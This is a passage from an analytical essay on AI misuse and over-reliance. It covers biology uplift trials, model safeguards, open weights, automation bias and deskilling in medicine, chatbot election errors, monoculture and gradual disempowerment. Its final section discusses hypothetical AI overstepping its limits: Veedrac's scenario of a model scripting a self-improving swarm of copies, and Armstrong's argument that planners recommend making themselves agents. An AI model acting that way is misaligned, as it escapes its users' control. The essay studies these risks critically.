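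These results are strong evidence against the objection for work done on a screen. The exception among the eight sets suggests that the models helped participants search the literature. In that set, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper behind the task, and the two groups did about equally well (58% without AI and 53% with it). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need for a search. The information was public, but finding the right paper and knowing that it is the right one may be most of the work for a novice.

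Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit in biology when they scored entire attack plans. Their participants had taken at least one relevant college course, and a plan can fail for many reasons besides a wrong answer to a biology question. Both results can be true if models help a great deal with parts of a project but much less with the whole.

### "Practical skill remains a barrier"

By early 2025, AI systems had begun to outscore specialists on biology tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, it was unclear whether a novice could use their help to get results in the laboratory. Many biologists would argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down.

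*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet.

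Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62. So few people in either group finished that the data are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a substantial help.

People who had AI made more partial progress. Of these, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests that models of that date probably gave a modest benefit and were unlikely to give a very large one. Both groups named YouTube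 as their most helpful resource.

A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks suggests that the low success rates are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they appear. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task that begins with choosing DNA pieces, which a person can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

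Much of what looked like a lack of laboratory skill was therefore the result of bad advice. The 41% may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, bad advice is a weaker protection than lack of skill, since developers are working to remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the reanalysis and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so these sources are not independent of one another. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further debate about the original.

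Even a clear laboratory result would not be an estimate of danger, and Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, stresses how far biosecurity evaluations are from providing one. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tried to narrow this gap by asking 77 biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

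The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. So the forecasters thought a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the risk. That seems reasonable, since the estimate also covers laboratory accidents and attackers who are not novices. But these estimates are opinions about an event with no good statistics, and most of the forecasters had just misjudged an eight-week experiment.

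### "Defenders gain too"

The same answers can help people protect themselves. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it before anyone attacks, and a model that explains how viruses behave can help someone design a vaccine. Each of the trials above compared people with and without AI on tasks an attacker would do or on neutral tasks, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

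Attackers and defenders face different obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders of critical systems need reliable tools and have no standard way to check the quality of AI ones, while attackers can use tools that often fail. Defenders against a disease also have to get a vaccine through trials and out to millions of people. Defenders of software have an advantage, because one repair can protect every user who installs it. The balance probably differs by field, and it depends partly on who gets access to the best models first.

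### Safeguards on a hosted model

When people use a model through a company's website or paid API, the company can limit misuse in several ways. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It can also watch for suspicious accounts and reserve some abilities for organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

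Several companies strengthened these measures in 2025 before they had proof of danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions. Good trials are slow, so if the companies had waited for proof, they would have released several generations of models without the stronger measures.

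There is little public evidence on how well the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants who had AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This is a poor result for the safeguards, but the figure slightly overstates their weakness. The questions came from scientific tests, and a model has good reason to answer some of them. Also, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study.

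Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But this would also harm honest users, because the model cannot reliably identify who is asking. Some of the wrong answers would go to people doing medical research, and honest users would have one more reason to distrust all of its answers.

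Vetted access avoids that problem by letting the company answer a known laboratory fully and a stranger cautiously. It is weaker against an attacker who belongs to a respectable institution. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked five worrying cases of biological research with Claude. Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. The cases do not establish that any of them meant harm, but the people best able to misuse a biology model may look like its ideal customers. Gounder also notes that no law required Anthropic to act.

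Other protections are outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, which makes the materials harder to get regardless of which model, if any, gave the advice.

### Removing hazardous training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data so that it would not extend what freely available systems could do.

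On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the company's cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement the new model would have made without them.

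A likely reason is that hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, and reports gains in every kind of coding. A model that has learned how programs work can probably infer many of their weaknesses without having read about attacks. Removal may work better when the danger comes from specific facts that a model could not infer from the rest of its training, which may be true of parts of biology. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers have not thoroughly tested many of these safeguards.

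Moonshot's restraint also had a limited effect on what attackers could obtain. By its own count, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

### Why open weights change the problem

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means the company publishes the numbers that make up the trained network and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Most of the safeguards above only work when users reach the model through the company. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the classifiers, and the company can't see their questions or cut off their access. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing. If the company discovers a danger after release, it can't recall the copies.

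Leaving data out of training matters more for open models than for hosted ones, because the data is still missing after someone downloads the model. This makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, since a user who has the missing material can train the model on it.

Specialised biology programs are more exposed to misuse than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools that found only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools were rated as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Most of these programs exist because they are useful in medicine, and openness lets scientists with small budgets use and check them. A rule that closed them all would certainly hinder research in order to prevent a harm whose size nobody has measured.

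Open models also shift the baseline for measuring uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether Beam would help novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. The trial found no statistically significant difference, and the report concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The trial is too small to support that conclusion, and a comparison between the two models can't rule out that both help much more than the internet alone.

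Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, since withholding the model achieves little if an equally helpful one is free to download. Over many releases, though, this method can miss a large change. If each of ten models made an attacker 10% more capable than the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the attacker would end up about 2.6 times as capable as at the start. Measuring the total increase requires a comparison group without any AI.

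## Users who stop checking, and many users following the same advice

Most users mean no harm, and their main protection is that a person reads each answer before acting on it. Karnofsky wanted operators to study the program's printout and to automate more of the process only after many good rounds. But after many good rounds, operators also come to think that studying the printout is a waste of time.

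Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and its users distrust it enough to catch nine errors in ten. Then 1% of its answers do damage. If the developers cut the error rate to 2%, but the users relax and catch only four errors in ten, 1.2% of the answers do damage, even though the tool makes a fifth as many errors. It is understandable that the users relax. If each check takes five minutes, they used to find an error after about 50 minutes of checking, and now it takes more than four hours.

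Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Deskilling is the loss of an ability from relying on a machine, and it makes people worse at checking answers when they do try. Medicine has the best evidence on both problems, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

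### When the advice is wrong

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the original suggestions. For the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

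*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which the second group's advice had no errors, so the effect on the cases with flawed advice was probably larger.

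However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be due to good advice raising one group's scores rather than bad advice lowering the other's. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Real products are wrong far less often, and no patient's treatment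 depended on the ratings, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in a clinic.

A tool can also mislead users by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually difficult set of images, but it compared the readers with their own unaided work. A missing warning may be harder to catch than a false one because it gives the reader nothing to disagree with.

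People also defer to human experts in this way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Showing sources is a popular remedy because it lets the reader check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers, which cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported the model's answers and could then change their own.

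In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. The citations were meant to help physicians catch the model's mistakes, but here they seem to have made the mistakes more convincing. The sample is small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for the model, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

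### Whether advice helps overall

The same physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's advice. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the corrections may have come simply from thinking again.

These results allow a rough estimate of how good a model must be to help. The physicians adopted the model's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own in 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. If the model's accuracy is a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the physician's, the advice helps on average when

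0.292 × a × 0.64 > 0.708 × (1 − a) × 0.35

which holds for any a above about 57%. So even a model that is less accurate than the physicians could improve their average, as long as they went on rejecting its bad answers at the same rate. The danger is that after a year of good answers they would not.

Large screening trials support the view that advice helps. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign that screening may have missed them, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). The trial did not measure deaths.

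The results are weaker for open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI outperformed those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not automatically outperform the AI alone. A hospital may conclude from such results that the physician's review adds little, and drop it to save time.

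Sánchez suggests an untested reason for the difference between the two kinds of task. A radiologist can recheck a spot marked by a mammography program in seconds, but checking a chatbot's fluent, finished diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. A user who can't easily tell good advice from bad gains little from a model that is usually right. This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

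The balance also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists became less accurate after seeing its advice in only 0.6% of all observations, or 32 (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026)). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a worse result from another pathology experiment. In 560 assessments with AI support, experts changed their judgment to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and making 38 new ones. Time pressure did not make the new mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

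Better displays can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a general instruction to be careful, a warning that appears only on doubtful answers helps people see which ones to check.

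### Losing the ability to check

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

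Before the program was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the program become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

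Another of their figures suggests a different explanation. On days when the program was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the program could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second is quite possible, because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme that January. The centres therefore took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. One is that doctors who had lost skill would be expected to find significantly fewer advanced growths, but these doctors did not.

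If the decline is real, it also weakens the evidence that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of these programs compare procedures done with and without AI, often by doctors who do both. If those doctors have become worse at working alone, the comparison makes the program look more helpful than it is.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar program. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the program, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the program, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between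 patients, that last figure was no better than the first, so using the program had neither improved their skills nor worsened them.

The Norwegian trial is the stronger one, because the researchers planned it in advance and it includes more than three times as many procedures. But most of the doctors used the program for only about a hundred procedures, and we can learn little from the results about the effects of using it for ten years, or about doctors who never learn to work without the program. The evidence so far that AI deskills experienced doctors is weak, but nobody has ruled out the possibility.

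Experiments outside medicine are shorter and have also had mixed results. In one with 168 people, those who had used AI on reading problems later solved 76% of problems without it, compared with 89% for people who had never had it (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026)). The former users also skipped more problems, so they may have lost patience more than skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no such harm. When participants later answered questions about a workplace problem without AI, less educated people who had used it earlier did slightly better than those who had not.

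In the logic puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI did worse on their own afterwards than their assisted performance suggested, while people who had never asked for AI did better than their earlier results suggested. Participants chose whether to use AI, so those who asked for it may have been weaker to begin with. Still, an organisation that sees only assisted work will not notice that its staff can no longer do the work alone until the tool fails.

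### A test on voting rules

A doctor can use their training to judge a system's answer, but someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline usually doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is wrong.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search features with questions people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied widely, with Claude wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for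 a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

McQue's NPR report on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), included Anthropic's objection that part of the test had used the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar. Because this comparison was internal, the figure for Claude is less certain than the others, but the objection does not explain the other chatbots' errors. In a separate test in September, ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, rated 29% of answers as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

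Neither test observed any voters, so nobody knows how many people acted on a wrong answer. Many people did ask Claude about the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's website and apps concerned elections or voting. Voters could have checked most of the answers on an official website in a minute, but they had no particular reason to.

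A chatbot can give the same wrong deadline to everyone in the district who asks, whereas a misinformed neighbour might mislead a few friends.

### Good advice that makes everyone slower

Many people can also come to harm by following the same good advice. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the classic case in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning and can go through A or through B:

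- Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that road, and A to End always takes 45.
- Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and B to End takes T/100.

The routes are equally good, so the drivers split evenly. Each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. Likewise, the road from B to End takes at most 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes from A to End. So every driver takes the link, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, because a route without the link would take 85 minutes. If all the drivers ignored the link, each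 would save 15 minutes.

Navigation apps matter here because they change how many drivers know about the link. Suppose it is a side street that only some drivers have discovered, and the rest still split evenly between the two old routes:

| Drivers who use the link | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
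| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

When a quarter of the drivers know the shortcut, they save 15 minutes and the others lose 5, which leaves the average unchanged. An app that tells everybody raises the average to 80 minutes. Its advice is still correct, because the shortcut is the fastest route for each driver who asks, however many others take it.

Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculated traffic on the street networks of Boston, London and New York. They found that drivers who each chose their own fastest route could take up to 30% longer than they would under the best possible coordination, and that closing certain streets would shorten trips. Rapoport and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of Routes in Congested Traffic Networks*, reproduced the paradox in laboratory experiments with paid volunteers. When they added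 a link to a simple network, most players moved to the slower outcome.

These results show that selfish routing wastes time, but they do not show how much of that waste the apps cause. The apps' share is hard to measure because they spread to most cities at about the same time and also do some good, by steering drivers around accidents and spreading traffic over roads that would otherwise be half empty. Their effect on side streets is easier to see. In January 2018 the borough of Leonia, New Jersey, near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 of its streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps kept sending commuters through them.

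### Shared mistakes and narrower ideas

People who consult the same few models can all be harmed because they make the same mistakes. This can happen even though most advice, unlike a driving route, doesn't get worse as more people follow it.

Suppose an employer's screening program wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If the applicant applies to three employers whose programs err independently, the probability that all three reject them is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three use the same program, the probability is 20%. Each employer's decisions are as accurate as before, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one is now rejected by all three.

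The employers can lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own judgment and still leave the firms with worse staff overall. Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and, as on Braess's roads, both can end up worse off. This happens because the firm that chooses second picks from the same ranking, with the same errors, instead of adding its own evidence about the applicants. Under other conditions, the gain in accuracy outweighs this loss.

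Using different models is only a partial solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than chance. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens safeguards that use one model to check another, including the traffic light that helped the physicians, because a checking model may approve mistakes that it would also make.

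Users' ideas can become more alike even when none of the AI's answers is wrong. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers who did not know which stories had AI ideas rated those stories as more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without AI. A writer who wants a better story therefore has a reason to ask for AI ideas, even though an editor who wants a varied collection might prefer that most writers did not.

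Switching models again helps less than one would hope. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers mostly described it as a river or a weaver. That does little harm, but similar answers would matter more if scientists used them to choose what to study or investors used them to decide what to buy. If everyone in a field tries the most promising approach and it fails, the field does worse than if people had tried several. Evidence from short stories falls far short of showing that AI has narrowed research, and people still bring different questions and knowledge to the same model.

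### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and these people can strike, quit or refuse an order. If AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a good reason to delegate a little more to it, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors. After enough of these steps, institutions no longer depend on people and have less reason to serve them.

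People could lose economic and political influence without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone. These losses reinforce one another, because people with less economic weight are less able to defend their political influence, and they may no longer learn why they should from a culture increasingly produced by machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent and count it as an existential risk.

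This argument can apply to tools even though a tool leaves every decision to a person. An official who signs whatever a model recommends adds little judgment. If the official can no longer evaluate the recommendation, or has no time to, people keep the formal power to decide while the outcome depends on the model. Experiments on automation bias give this limited support. In Chanda's study, physicians who had been right before seeing wrong advice rejected it about two-thirds of the time, which is far from automatic approval but poor protection against a rare disaster. The later steps of the argument, in which institutions turn away from human interests, rest on historical reasoning and have no comparable evidence.

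The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the failure is plausible if developers learn to make each AI system, at little extra cost, do what its user intends. He argued that people with loyal and highly capable AI advisers could ask whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. They would also keep their votes and property, and could watch their governments more closely than before.

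Braess's drivers show the limits of this reply. If every driver had an honest adviser that understood the paradox, it would explain that the link is making everyone late. But when asked for the fastest route, it would still recommend the link, because a driver who takes it needs 80 minutes and one who avoids it needs 85. Good advice to individuals does not solve problems like this one, because they cannot solve them by acting separately.

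But drivers can also ask their advisers which rule to vote for, and the advisers would recommend closing the link. Leonia's residents got such a rule within a few years of noticing the traffic, although a judge struck down the first version. Kulveit's group and its critics disagree mainly about whether this remedy would still be available. People would have to notice the loss while institutions still need their cooperation, and agree on a rule that also binds competitors in other countries.

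## How question-answering systems become agents

A person who approves whatever a model recommends is a weak safeguard, but nothing happens until that person decides. Connecting the model's output to software that acts on it turns the tool into an agent and removes that safeguard.

### The paperclip script

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagines a text predictor that seems too limited to be dangerous. It has no memory between questions, fits about ten seconds of human thought into each answer, and does not know what day it is. Nothing in its training ever rewarded it for gathering resources. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short script for the computer's command line. The script would do three things:

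1. Ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. Send each idea to a fresh copy of the model and ask for code that carries it out.
3. Run whatever code comes back.

The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The code might have crashed, placed a dozen orders, or sent thousands of emails. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were poorly coordinated and written code to track the remaining time, store results, and improve the original script. In the worst case, this would have grown into a swarm of programs that keeps improving itself to get paperclips.

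The model wrote the script because training had made it good at finding answers that work, and a program that keeps trying ideas works well for many purposes. It had no desire for paperclips or to become an agent. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from being very good at finding effective answers, and that agents are among the most effective answers. The title, "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth", refers to this idea. A rule against scripts that call the model that wrote them would not help much, because the model could suggest calling a different one.

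The beginning of the story is much more believable than the end. Even the short script misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the copies would have received a blank request. A self-improving swarm would need thousands of such programs to work without anyone to fix them. The user also found it easy to refuse, and Veedrac acknowledges that refusing would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the script run. The story is right that an agent can be a piece of text, which does nothing until someone runs it.

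### How scaffolding works

Veedrac's script is a crude form of scaffolding. Developers now use a loop like this one:

1. The scaffolding sends the model the user's goal, a list of available commands, and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model writes the next command, such as one that opens a web page or edits a file.
3. The scaffolding executes the command and adds the result to the record.
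4. The loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or money.

The record gives the model a memory it otherwise lacks, and the loop lets a model that runs only briefly at a time work on one goal for hours. The whole system therefore lacks the weaknesses that made the model look safe on its own. The loop is the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011, and someone who inspected only the model would still find an oracle.

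For several years, the main obstacle to building agents was that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time at 99% per step, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. Somebody chatting with the two models might barely notice the difference, but only the second would make a useful agent. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why the first popular attempts, such as AutoGPT in 2023, mostly disappointed people, while similar loops around better models succeeded.

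One commenter thought Veedrac's essay separated agency from optimisation too neatly. The commenter argued that it treats finding good actions as the powerful part and carrying them out as an afterthought, but real plans go wrong, so anyone carrying them out has to keep thinking. Veedrac answered that the script requests each action when it needs one instead of planning everything in advance, and that the ability to name a good next action differs from being the agent that takes it.

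Scaffolding works the way Veedrac describes, but the commenter was right that acting well takes skills that aren't needed to answer a single question. A model may write an excellent plan and still fail to detect at step 40 that step 12 went wrong. Developers now train models on long tasks to build these skills, so a model that performs well in a loop is no longer quite the plain text predictor of the story.

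### Imitating people who have goals

A predictor can also learn agent-like behaviour from its training text. People usually write because they want something, so a model will predict the next line of a salesperson's email better if it can infer what the salesperson wants. The same ability lets it write what a person with a given goal would do next. This is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns which actions people took in which situations. The system thereby learns a rule for choosing actions, even if its developers trained it only to predict.

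In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers the worry that a clever tool might contain planning processes that discover dangerous intermediate goals and act on them. Branwen thought this risk was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the part of an agent.

People disagree about how much agency the same language models have. One commenter in an online discussion found surprisingly little, because a model responds to a prompt, then stops, and shows no drive to change the world. Another replied that the models have a lot of agency. They write plans that nobody requested, and within weeks of GPT-3's release in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

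These views are compatible. A goal that a model imitates lasts about as long as the text that evokes it. In a chat, the goal may last a few replies, and then the model is as passive as the first commenter said. Scaffolding can give the model the same goal at every step for days. The model may also imitate behavior the user did not ask for, since the people in the training text who pursue goals sometimes lie or refuse to give up.

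### Plans that recommend more AI

An AI that only makes plans might recommend that it be turned into an agent. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, including the AI itself. For almost any goal, a very capable planner would therefore find that the best plan is to turn the planner into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated project that has this effect at some stage, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the AI and do what it recommends.

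A commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the planner's calculation but not the contents of the plan. The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

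Google Maps is safe from this problem because it compares only routes, so it can't recommend letting the program drive. Armstrong's argument applies to planners that can evaluate any action and have enough information about themselves to include their own use among the options. Language models come much closer to that than route finders do, because their answers can be any text and their training data includes a great deal about AI. Armstrong agreed that the argument holds in a toy example and that the open question is how far it generalises.

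Today such a recommendation would not be sinister, since a consultant would also recommend automating an office that pastes a chatbot's answers into a spreadsheet all day. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Automation has often moved in such steps, from a program that answers questions, to one that does a job on request, to one that runs in the background without being asked.

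### The time a human check takes

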